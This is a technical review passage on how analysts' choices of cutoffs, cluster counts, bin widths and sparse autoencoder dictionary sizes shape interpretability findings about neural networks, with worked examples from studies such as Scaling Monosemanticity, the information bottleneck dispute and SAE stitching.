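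Both studies give evidence against treating every positive value as a detection, but they disagree about the strongest values. Goldberg and colleagues found these the most reliable, whereas Haider and colleagues found a neuron whose middle values went with technology articles and whose highest values went with a mixture of technology and business. Much of the difference comes from what they studied. An analyst fits a concept vector so that higher scores mean more of the concept, but nobody fitted the neuron to technology, so its activation need not rise steadily as a text becomes more about technology.

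The strength of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent's activation can matter little for detecting a concept and still help to distinguish one class from another. In the SuperActivator study, SAE latents detected concepts about equally well at every cutoff, probably because training had already pushed most weak values to zero. Yet Haider and colleagues found that silencing a latent only when its activation fell within one class's range did less harm to other classes than silencing it completely.

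### What is lost without magnitude

Training without magnitudes is a direct way to test what they contribute. Quirke and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs in which every latent that TopK keeps is set to one, whatever its pre-activation value. On SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, the average latent became easier to explain, or at least no harder, at every layer and sparsity level they tried. But replacing the original component with a binary transcoder raised the model's prediction loss more than using an ordinary transcoder did.

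Weighting latents by how often they fire also eliminated the gain in interpretability. The binary transcoders had developed a few latents that had no discernible meaning and fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens. No latent in the ordinary transcoder used for comparison fired on more than 10%. A few very active latents barely affect a plain average. If 990 latents each score 0.9 and fire on 0.1% of tokens, and ten latents each score 0.5 and fire on half of all tokens, the plain average is about 0.90. But the ten latents account for about five of every six firings, so the weighted average is 0.57. The weighted average is closer to what someone explaining a particular output would encounter, because it describes a latent picked at random from those active on a token rather than from the whole dictionary.

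Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into the frequent latents, and that some mixing of meanings cannot be removed from neural activity, but they say they cannot prove it. A less sweeping explanation is that some quantities really are graded, and binary latents can express a graded quantity only by using several latents for it. The researchers suggest dictionaries with both binary and continuous latents. The result did not carry over to the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, where the binary version stayed ahead after weighting (0.80 against 0.66 on one of the two tests), although that was a single training run. When they fine-tuned both versions and used a few latents to classify texts, the binary one did better at three of the four layers.

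Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, also tested on-or-off activations, inside the network under study. They trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, then cut each model down to the few components it needed for a simple task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In the binarization test, they replaced each remaining component's output with one of two values, depending on which side of a midpoint it fell. They fitted the two values to each component, so the test keeps a typical size for "on" and discards only the variation around it.

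Binarizing a task's circuit often didn't ruin its performance, but the results were noisy. Models with more total parameters or more nonzero weights tended to do better, even though extra nonzero weights make the circuits larger. Adding nonzero weights can therefore make a network easier to describe in terms of on and off but make its circuits harder to read.

In the task of closing nested lists, one component takes one value outside any list, another inside a list, and a third inside a list within a list, so describing it as on or off would miss the nesting depth. The model computes this depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and cause the model to leave the outer bracket unclosed. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, as did ordinary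 dense models of similar ability. Knowing only that the component is on inside lists would not have been enough to predict this failure. A later attention head turns the depth into a yes-or-no signal for nested lists, so researchers can look for that cutoff in the network instead of choosing one.

### Conclusions that survive a different cutoff

In some analyses, moving the cutoff changes how detailed a finding is without reversing it. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) infer what information an activation vector contains by collecting the inputs that produce nearly the same vector and looking for what those inputs have in common. The analyst must choose a cutoff for how close the vectors have to be. In a small model trained on addition, the researchers examined one vector from the sum 550 + 737. With a tight cutoff, every matching sum had a first number in the five hundreds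 and a second in the seven hundreds. With a looser cutoff, the two could appear in either order. With a still looser one, the matching sums had in common only that one number was in the five hundreds.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the threshold affects granularity but not direction. This is because every input within a small distance is also within a larger one, so anything true of all the inputs in the larger set must also be true of those in the smaller set. This would not be guaranteed with a different measure of distance.

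The guarantee also does not mean that the finer description matters. At another position in the same model, the plus sign, the nearest matches for 982 + 347 all had a first number in the 980s, which suggests that the vector stores that number's first two digits. But the vectors for all possible inputs were within 0.0184 of one another at that position, well below the cutoffs of 0.1 that Huang and colleagues used in other tasks. Replacing the vector with its average had practically no effect on the model's answers, so the model was not using the information about the digits stored there.

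In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of stability, namely whether tasks of the same kind rely on the same neurons. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. They estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two versions by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. They then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and measured the overlap between tasks by intersection over union (IoU).

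Tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The pattern held for thresholds that kept anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of neurons. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. This is evidence that the pattern doesn't merely reflect shared vocabulary, though GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models.

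The ratio cannot stay the same over such a span. If a share q of the neurons were selected at random for each of two tasks, the overlap would be q/(2 − q), which is 0.05% when q is 0.1% and 2.6% when q is 5%. At the 0.1% setting, the overlap within domains is about 260 times what chance would give. At 5%, even two identical sets would overlap only 39 times as much as chance. If every neuron were kept, both overlaps would be 100% and the ratio would be exactly 1. Widening the selection also brings in neurons that matter less to the task, whose ranks depend more on noise. The finding of four times as much overlap therefore applies only to the top 0.1%. The effect can still exist at every cutoff, because it requires only that two tasks in the same domain share more of their important neurons than two tasks in different domains do.

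The size of the effect also depends on the choice of tasks. When Han and colleagues disrupted one task's top neurons, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain, compared with 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, and it had the largest drop within a domain, at 32.0 points. The drop was 20.4 points for language, 16.0 for physical reasoning and 7.9 for social reasoning. Each of these four drops exceeds the corresponding drop across domains, but weighting the domains equally would lower the same-domain average from 26 points to 19.

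## Cluster counts and bin widths

A single cutoff divides activations into two groups. Clustering and binning divide them into more, and the analyst has to choose how many. La Rosa and colleagues, for example, used five activation ranges for each vision neuron. Analysts also have to choose the number of groups when they cluster whole activation vectors. Researchers have interpreted these clusters as the states of a machine, the symbols of a code or the separate mechanisms behind a task.

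### Why a better fit cannot settle the count

Binning cuts a range into intervals of fixed width and treats all values in an interval as equal. K-means sets the boundaries from the data instead. The analyst picks the number of clusters, K. The algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Its error is the sum of the squared distances from the points to their centres.

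For the six values 1, 2, 3, 9, 10 and 11, the lowest possible error is 100 with one cluster, 4 with two, 2.5 with three, 1 with four, 0.5 with five and 0 with six. Adding a cluster never raises this minimum, because one can keep the old centres and put the new one on a point that has no centre. With six clusters the description is exact but useless, since it only lists the data again. Splitting bins in half has the same effect.

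Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat clustering as a primitive explanation of a network, in which a typical member of each cluster stands in for the rest. One can test how well this explanation predicts the network's behaviour, and the number of clusters controls how simple it is. On this view, choosing the number of clusters means balancing simplicity against accuracy, and there need not be a true number. They also note that a clustering is not a causal account, because it leaves out the steps by which the network reaches its output.

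The oldest criterion for choosing K is the elbow, the point at which the error stops falling steeply. In the example, the elbow is clearly at two. The evenly spaced values 1 to 6 form no groups, but their errors of 17.5, 4, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 also have an elbow at two, so using this criterion means assuming that the data contain groups.

The gap statistic, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2001, tries to remove that assumption. It compares the logarithm of the error with its average on artificial data spread evenly over the same range:

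Gap(K) = average of log W*(K) − log W(K)

Here W is the error on the real data and W* is the error on the artificial data. The usual rule is to choose the smallest K whose gap is at least the gap for K + 1 minus an allowance for sampling error. This method uses an evenly filled box as its standard of "no structure". A single curved band of points has no separate groups either, but because it doesn't fill a box evenly, its gap can keep growing as more clusters are placed along the curve.

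Researchers can use stability criteria to choose the number of clusters, K. They repeat the clustering on different samples and keep a K that gives the same groups. This assumes that only real groups recur, but arbitrary ones can too. If data points evenly fill a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, k-means with K = 2 will cut it across the middle nearly every time.

Held-out criteria fit the clusters on some of the data and score them on the rest. This is less useful for plain k-means, because adding centres usually reduces the distance to new points too. It works better for a Gaussian mixture, which assigns a probability to each new point and scores badly if some of its components fit accidents of the sample. But a Gaussian mixture assumes bell-shaped groups, and may need two components for one lopsided group. Another test is whether the clusters predict something that the clustering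 never used, such as the network's output. A count chosen this way suits that prediction but may not suit another.

### Finite-state machines in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of activations from each step to the next. Around 1990, several groups trained such networks on simple formal languages and then extracted finite-state machines from them, which are lists of states with rules for moving between them. Giles and colleagues, for example, cut each neuron's range into q equal intervals and treated the resulting cells as candidate states. A network with N neurons has q to the power N possible cells, so the set of candidate states that extraction starts from depends heavily on q.

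John Kolen objected in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that these methods can return illusory finite-state descriptions. If a network is sensitive to small differences, two vectors in the same cell can develop differently, and the discrete measurement hides this. The extracted machine then depends on how the observer divides the space.

A one-number system illustrates the problem (the example is not Kolen's). The state x lies between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops any whole number, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and then 0.2. An analyst who cuts the range into halves finds two states, each of which can lead to either, so the sequence looks like coin tossing. An analyst who cuts it into thirds finds three states that follow rules. The first and last thirds never lead directly to each other, and the middle third never leads directly to itself. Both descriptions are correct, but neither two nor three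 is the number of states in the system. No division into two or more intervals gives every interval a single successor, because doubling separates nearby states. Two states that differ by 0.001 differ by about 0.5 after nine steps.

An extracted machine can still reflect real structure in the network. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that if a recurrent network performs a finite-state computation reliably in the presence of noise, its activation space must contain separate regions that correspond to the states of the smallest machine that performs that computation. So the useful evidence, which a neat transition diagram doesn't provide, is whether vectors in the same cell lead to similar behavior and whether moving the network from one cell to another changes what it does next.

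### Codes built into the network

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, train a network to work with a fixed set of vectors instead of clustering the activations of a finished one. At chosen points in a language model they insert a codebook, usually of 10,000 vectors called codes. The codebook compares the incoming activation vector with every code by cosine similarity and passes on the sum of the few most similar codes. If it passes on only one code, the layer can be in at most 10,000 states. They then train the whole network further with the codebooks in place, so it can adapt to them.

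They tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors. The model reads each two-digit state as two separate digits, and each of its main layers has only 128 neurons. In the later layers they found codes for single states and others for some of the 686 possible combinations of a state and the digit after it. The codes detected states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at thresholds that matched the codes' recall.

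The stronger test was an intervention of the kind needed to answer Kolen's objection. Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active codes in several layers with those for a different state, and the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the successors of that state. Replacing the codes in a single layer had much less effect. In a model trained on children's stories, switching on the codes for dragons raised the share of stories that mention a dragon from 2.5% to 65%.

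However, only between 11 and 3,071 of the 10,000 codes in each codebook were ever active on the test sequences, so the codebook's size is not a count of states. Starting with fewer codes still made the model less accurate, even though most went unused. The categories also change from layer to layer. Later layers often use one code for several states, which tend to have similar successors. This suggests that the network has begun to represent its prediction instead of its input. Each grouping has a sensible reason, but the network as a whole has no single number of categories.

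The model with the clearest codes produced valid transitions only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the model without codebooks. Reaching 96% took larger codebooks with 128 active codes each instead of one. The interventions are good evidence that the retrained model uses its codes, but not that the original model was already discrete. When Tamkin and colleagues put codebooks on the attention heads and trained them together with the network, 96% of transitions were valid. When they froze the network and trained the codebooks only to reproduce its activations, 43% were valid.

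### The information bottleneck dispute

Bin width was central to a dispute about how networks learn. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much each layer's activations reveal about which input the network received, a quantity called mutual information. Their main network had 4,096 possible inputs and used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They divided this range into 30 bins to estimate the mutual information. The estimate rose early in training and later fell, and they argued that this second phase, called compression, allows networks to generalise.

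The network is deterministic, so if every input produces a different activation vector, the vector identifies the input exactly, and the mutual information is log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits, throughout training. Any fall in the estimate must then come from different vectors landing in the same bins.

Eight equally likely inputs are enough to show how. Suppose that their weighted sums at one neuron are ±0.1, ±0.3, ±0.5 and ±0.7, and that training multiplies the weights by five. The table gives the entropy of the binned activation in bits, which for a deterministic neuron is the same as the estimated information. (A value on a boundary goes into the upper bin.)

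| Bin width | tanh, before | tanh, after | ReLU, before | ReLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 3.00 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With bins of width 0.2, the tanh neuron appears to lose more than a bit. Its larger sums now give 0.905, 0.987 and 0.998, which share a bin. With bins of 0.01 these values are still separate and nothing is lost, while bins of 0.5 are too coarse to register any change. The ReLU neuron, whose output has no upper limit, spreads its values out as the weights grow, so its estimate rises or stays level. (It really does lose one bit compared with tanh, because it turns all four negative sums into zero.)

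Saxe and colleagues made this argument in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018), with experiments on full networks. Tanh networks compressed as their activations approached the limits of their range, but ReLU networks generally did not. They also found that some networks generalised without compressing and others compressed without generalising well. This last finding is stronger evidence against the original theory than the binning problem, because it would matter even if the estimates were perfect.

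In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each neuron's output, which makes the mutual information a meaningful quantity that can change during training. Some of these noisy networks compressed because vectors for inputs of the same class moved closer together. In the original deterministic network, narrow enough bins brought the estimate back towards the constant 12 bits. The researchers concluded that the earlier binned estimates had measured clustering. The fall in the curves therefore reflected a change in the network but not a loss of information, and its size depended on the bins.

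The role of the activation function is less settled than the table might suggest. Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) used bins that adapt to each network's activity and found compression in some networks whose activation functions do not saturate, though results varied widely with the random starting weights. Adaptive bins are a reasonable way to compare functions with different ranges, but they are still a choice of bins that can affect the result. Researchers can check whether a layer's vectors cluster by class directly from the distances between them, without estimating information.

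### Scores that hardly move while the clusters change

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) introduces FeatureFinder, a tool that searches for SAE latents connected with a topic. To group prompts by their latent activations, it links each prompt to its nearest neighbours and then looks for tightly connected communities in the resulting network. The number of clusters depends on two settings the analyst chooses, the number of neighbours and a "resolution".

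They tried 18 settings on 3,400 prompts, 200 in each of 17 languages, and compared the clusters with the languages. Normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, stayed between 0.151 and 0.175, and they call the clustering robust. But the number of clusters ranged from 185 to 396, and the highest adjusted Rand index (ARI) was nearly twice the lowest. ARI measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of prompts belongs together, corrected for chance.

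| Setting | Clusters | ARI | NMI | NMI of equal-sized random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest clusters | 185 | 0.031 | 0.155 | about 0.13 |
| Default | 271 | 0.024 | 0.167 | about 0.17 |
| Most clusters | 396 | 0.016 | 0.175 | about 0.21 |

The last column is a calculation, not a result from the study. NMI is not corrected for chance, and a random group of eight or nine prompts cannot contain 17 languages in equal shares, so even random clusters of that size would score above zero. The real clusters probably differ a lot in size, which lowers the NMI expected by chance, and the positive ARI shows that they match the languages slightly better than chance. But the number of clusters alone could explain part of NMI's steadiness and perhaps all of its rise.

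Even a properly corrected score would not show that the clusters are stable. For example, four points at the corners of a square can be split into left and right pairs or into top and bottom pairs. Both splits have the same error, but no two points are together in both. Testing stability requires comparing the clusters from one setting with those from another. For FeatureFinder, comparing the lists of latents it returns would be even more useful, but the sweep did not include this comparison.

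The sample mattered more than any of the 18 settings. In the main benchmark, with 20 languages and 500 prompts per language, the ARI was 0.315, about ten times the best value in the sweep. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the difference to the sweep's smaller amount of data. If so, the sweep tested the settings on so little data that the method barely worked.

Another sweep found no consistent trend. In *Lost and Found in Translation*, Hayashi (2026) studied small variational autoencoders. These networks have an encoder that turns an input into a position in a continuous space and a decoder that rebuilds the input from that position. The study divides the space into K regions twice, once by where the encoder puts its inputs and once by what the decoder produces. Codebook agreement is the share of positions that get the same region label both times.

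As K rose from 2 to 6, average agreement on images of digits rose from 0.759 to 0.872. On breast cancer data it fell from 0.939 to 0.905, about as much as results typically varied between the five seeds. These figures are hard to compare because chance agreement depends on K. Two unrelated labellings with equal-sized groups would agree half the time when K is 2 but only a sixth of the time when K is 6. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.85 on the digits and stays about level on the breast cancer data, at 0.88 and 0.89. The fall in the raw breast cancer figures may therefore reflect only the lower level of chance agreement.

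Hayashi also used artificial data with ten known groups. Agreement was highest, at about 0.88, with 8 or 10 clusters, and declined at 15 and 20. This is encouraging, but it comes from one seed, and the score did not distinguish 8 clusters from 10. Agreement also depends on which positions are labeled. On a dataset of two interlocking crescents, it was 0.994 when Hayashi labeled each input's average position but 0.522, close to chance, with positions sampled from the full spread that the encoder allows. The sweep from 2 to 6 used average positions. Hayashi advises sweeping the number of codes or justifying the choice.

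### How many mechanisms a task seems to have

Circuit studies usually collect examples of a task, average the importance of each connection over all of them, and return one circuit, which amounts to setting the number of clusters to one. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that a good score does not justify that choice. The score is faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers when everything outside it is disabled. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. The circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. Yet a single circuit found from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, and nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits.

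They instead cluster the examples first. For each example they list the connections that carry 99% of the total importance, compress each list to 20 numbers, run k-means and find a circuit for each cluster. For mixtures of different tasks, they choose the number of clusters, K, with the gap statistic. In GPT-2 they mixed two tasks, each in three variants. One was to continue a repeated sequence. The other was to complete a sentence in which one of two named people hands something over, where the right answer is the other person's name. The gap statistic gave seven clusters, and every cluster contained examples of only one task.

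With other clustering algorithms or another way of compressing the lists, the gap statistic gave 6, 7 or 12 clusters on the same data, so seven is not a count of GPT-2's mechanisms. The separation between the tasks is better supported, because circuits from the clusters worked on one task and almost never on the other, whereas circuits from random groups of the same sizes worked on both. That conclusion requires at least two clusters but doesn't depend on there being seven.

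Choosing the number of clusters becomes a serious problem within a single task. On sets of examples with two or three known variants, the gap statistic gave a median of ten clusters. Rai and colleagues therefore set K to the number of variants, which they call an oracle choice because someone studying an unfamiliar task would not know that number. Their results show what clustering can recover when it is given the correct count.

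Even then, the clusters were informative mainly where the variants differed most. The researchers compared 136 pairs of variants by testing each variant's circuit on the other. In seven pairs, neither circuit worked on the other variant, and clustering largely separated the two variants in all seven. The circuits found from the clusters were clearly specialised in four of these pairs and less clearly in a fifth, compared with two of seven for random groups. In the other 129 pairs, at least one circuit worked on both variants, and clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Finding two clusters in such a case is therefore not enough to infer two mechanisms. More direct evidence would be that each circuit fails on the other cluster's examples, and by more than circuits from random groups do.

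## Dictionary size and the features that appear, split or combine

The width of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is another count that the analyst chooses. Bricken and colleagues found an early example of feature splitting when they compared the SAEs they had trained on their one-layer model. The wider SAEs had more latents for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. An SAE with 512 latents had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every base64 token. An SAE with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

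Two of the three latents were easy to tell apart because one preferred letters and the other digits. The third fired on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The researchers worked this out only after they saw that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", a token that decodes to six spaces. Together, the three latents covered about the same tokens as the single latent in the smaller SAE.

These splits followed differences in what the model predicts. Two digits in a row would normally form a single token, so a token made of digits is seldom followed by another digit, and the digit latent made digits less likely as the next token. For the word "the" in mathematical prose, the 512-latent SAE had one latent, which made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely. The 16,384-latent SAE had one for machine learning, which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and another for abstract algebra,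 which did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup".

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that a smaller one represents the same features less specifically. If so, the choice of SAE width matters less than it seems to, because it changes only the level of detail. But latents could merge as well as split from one width to the next, so they did not form a tree, which already complicated this account.

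### Concepts that appear only in larger dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens.

| Latents | Dead | Live (approximate) | Latents for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
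| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 11 |

San Francisco is an example of splitting, and the latents about it stayed at roughly one in a million of the live latents. The extra width also added a new subject. The two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes, close in direction to the San Francisco ones, and the smallest SAE had nothing similar nearby.

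Templeton and colleagues tested which concepts get a latent by giving the model prompts that named a concept, such as a chemical element, and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether the explanation was mainly about the concept. They did this for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Elements that appear often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not.

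The cutoff was similar in all four categories. A concept became more likely than not to have its own latent at a frequency slightly below one in N, where N is the number of live latents. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to be likely to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Because so many latents died, a dictionary 32 times wider captured concepts only about 11 times rarer.

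The rule helps in interpreting a latent's absence. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. The SAE's reconstruction may still contain information about the others, spread over several latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. It is unclear whether the cutoff depends on the SAE's training data or Sonnet's, because the two were similar. If it depends on the SAE's, an analyst who trains an SAE on medical papers will find more medical features in the same network.

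### Stitching two dictionaries together

A wider SAE therefore seems to add both detail and content, but examples alone cannot show how much of each. Leask and colleagues separated the two by moving latents between SAEs. They used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with the same sparsity penalty and 300 million tokens each. The narrowest had 768 latents, and each successive SAE had twice as many, up to 98,304. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, while the squared reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

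For any two of these SAEs, stitching works as follows:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the decoder direction in the smaller one with the highest cosine similarity to it.
2. If that similarity is 0.7 or less, call the latent novel. Otherwise call it a reconstruction latent.
3. Insert the novel latents into the smaller SAE and measure the change in error. Inserting a latent means adding its activation times its direction to the SAE's output.
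4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE that it resembles by more than 0.7. Then swap each linked group as a whole, taking out the old latents and putting in the new ones.

The last step swaps latents because adding a second latent for "with" to an SAE that already has one would count the same information twice.

*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier report on the method, gives the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents. When latents were inserted one at a time, 628 of the 657 novel latents reduced the error and 598 of the 879 reconstruction latents increased it. The similarity rule thus predicted the direction of the effect for 80% of the latents, which is decent for a cutoff that Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary. Inserting all 657 novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than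 the smaller one's, so the novel latents supplied about half of the improvement. Most swaps increased the error slightly but left fewer latents active.

Insertion may be too easy a test, because the stitched SAE has more latents active on each input than the original, and almost any SAE reconstructs better when it can use more latents. Leask and colleagues also compared the SAEs' errors without inserting anything. The 1,536-latent SAE had a latent for the phrase "make sure", whereas the closest latent in the smaller SAE was for "suggest", "note" and "report", with a similarity of 0.35. Where the "make sure" latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 above its level on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 above its own. The average over all 657 novel latents showed a similar pattern. The novel latents are also too numerous to be accidents of training, because when Leask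 and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7.

This is good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete and part of their error comes from content they lack altogether. Novel latents appeared at each of the four doublings from 768 to 12,288. The larger SAEs may be incomplete too, since the series does not indicate a width at which novel latents would stop appearing.

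Some reconstruction latents are ordinary splits of a broader latent. In reply to a reader, Bussmann and Leask said that a single weekday latent in the smallest SAE became separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on in the SAE with 49,152 latents, and that its direction was close to the average of theirs. The reader had suggested checking whether such narrow latents fire together. They are alternatives within one category if they rarely do, as one would expect of weekdays, but if they often fire in varying mixtures, they are more like the red, green and blue that define a colour, and it would be misleading to call them separate kinds of thing.

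### Why a wide dictionary combines features

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which ordinary splitting does not explain. Leask and colleagues suspected that these latents combined features, as "blue square" does in their example of coloured shapes. Training would produce such combinations because it rewards sparsity, and one active latent for "blue square" is sparser than separate latents for "blue" and "square".

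Suppose the network represents blue and square by perpendicular unit vectors, b and s, so that a blue square gives the activation vector b + s. Either dictionary can rebuild this vector exactly.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active on a blue square | Activations | L1 cost | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours and forms | 6 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | √2 | 1.41 | 0 |

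The second L1 cost is √2 because b + s has length √2, by Pythagoras, and a latent with a unit-length direction needs that activation to reproduce it. Combining the features saves 0.59λ on every input, where λ is the penalty coefficient. With n perpendicular features in equal amounts, the cost falls from n to √n. For b and s, combining also reduces a penalty that counts active latents from two to one, and in a TopK SAE it lets another latent be active.

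Colour and form vary independently in this example, so blue is no more common among squares than among other forms. A network that handled colour and form separately would produce exactly these activation vectors. The preference for combinations comes from the penalty, so more data would not remove it.

Two things limit how far a dictionary can use latents for combinations such as "blue square". The first is the number of latents required. Three attributes with ten values each need 30 latents if each value has its own, but 1,000 if each combination does. The second is that a combined latent represents its parts in a fixed proportion. If blue is at full strength and square at half, the vector is b + 0.5s, and the "blue square" latent leaves a squared error of at least 0.125. Using the combined latent then gives a lower total loss only if λ is large enough.

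A wider dictionary loosens both limits because it has room for more combinations and for several versions of each, such as a strong blue with a faint square.

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on one distribution of data, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower total of error and penalty than the best possible dictionary of two. With 1,000 directions to choose from, one is nearly always close to whatever mixture comes up. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct every input perfectly without explaining anything, because it would be a lookup table.

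Feature splitting needs the same caution, because a narrower latent can lower the loss whether or not the network makes the distinction. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies.

The 0.7 rule can also misclassify combinations of existing features as novel. A latent that mixes three perpendicular features equally has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. The insertion test guards against this, because inserting such a latent would count the three features twice and normally raise the error.

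### Taking latents apart

If the latents in a wide SAE are combinations, they should be possible to break down. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained a dictionary of 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of one GPT-2 SAE, with about four meta-latents active per direction.

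The latent for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The rugby latent split into meta-latents for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words that start with R. The meta-latents for Android, the operating system, included ones for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

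In a test on 1,000 latents, GPT-4o-mini read the descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and chose which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, which shows that meta-latents are usually related to the latent they make up. The test was fairly easy, though, because the four wrong options were random latents. The description "sports activities" alone would often be enough to pick out a latent for rugby.

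The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction was only slightly worse. So the wide SAE's latents can be described fairly well as mixtures of a narrow SAE's latents.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions, which is far more than chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions. But with 45% of the variance unexplained, the leftover part of a typical direction is still about two thirds as long as the direction itself (√0.45 is 0.67). Some of it may be noise, or parts that a larger meta-SAE would have found. Some of it may be specific to Einstein, since most of the listed parts, apart from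 the capital E, also fit Max Planck, another famous German scientist.

Splitting a direction into other directions also doesn't show that the network's feature has parts. Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide SAEs are often not atomic, meaning that they can be broken into smaller units. Bricken and colleagues had offered another explanation, that related directions are close together because related concepts call for similar predictions. On that account, Einstein could be a single feature whose direction partly coincides with "scientist" because both make words about physics more likely. The meta-SAE result fits either explanation, but it is evidence against the hope that widening an SAE will, by itself, lead to smaller and smaller indivisible pieces.

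Changing the network's activity would give more direct evidence, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends a causal test of whether split latents have distinct roles. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, ran one on a pair of latents from an SAE with about 65,000 latents. One fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first fired on 316 tokens in the sample and the second on 57, with only seven in common, yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang separately added the same amount of each direction at places where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the model's score for the same test word, by 0.56 and 0.61, and the two patterns of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

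The latents in this pair fire on different texts but have almost the same effect, at least for that word, which Zhang and Wang call sharding. By contrast, the latents for "the" in machine learning and in algebra favoured different next words. An analyst who only reads the texts on which latents fire would count two features in each case.

### What width does to practical tests

Test scores could in principle settle the choice of width. SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and Karvonen and colleagues compared widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Two scores generally rose with width in every design. One measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. The other measures how well a judge model can use a written description of a latent to predict where it fires.

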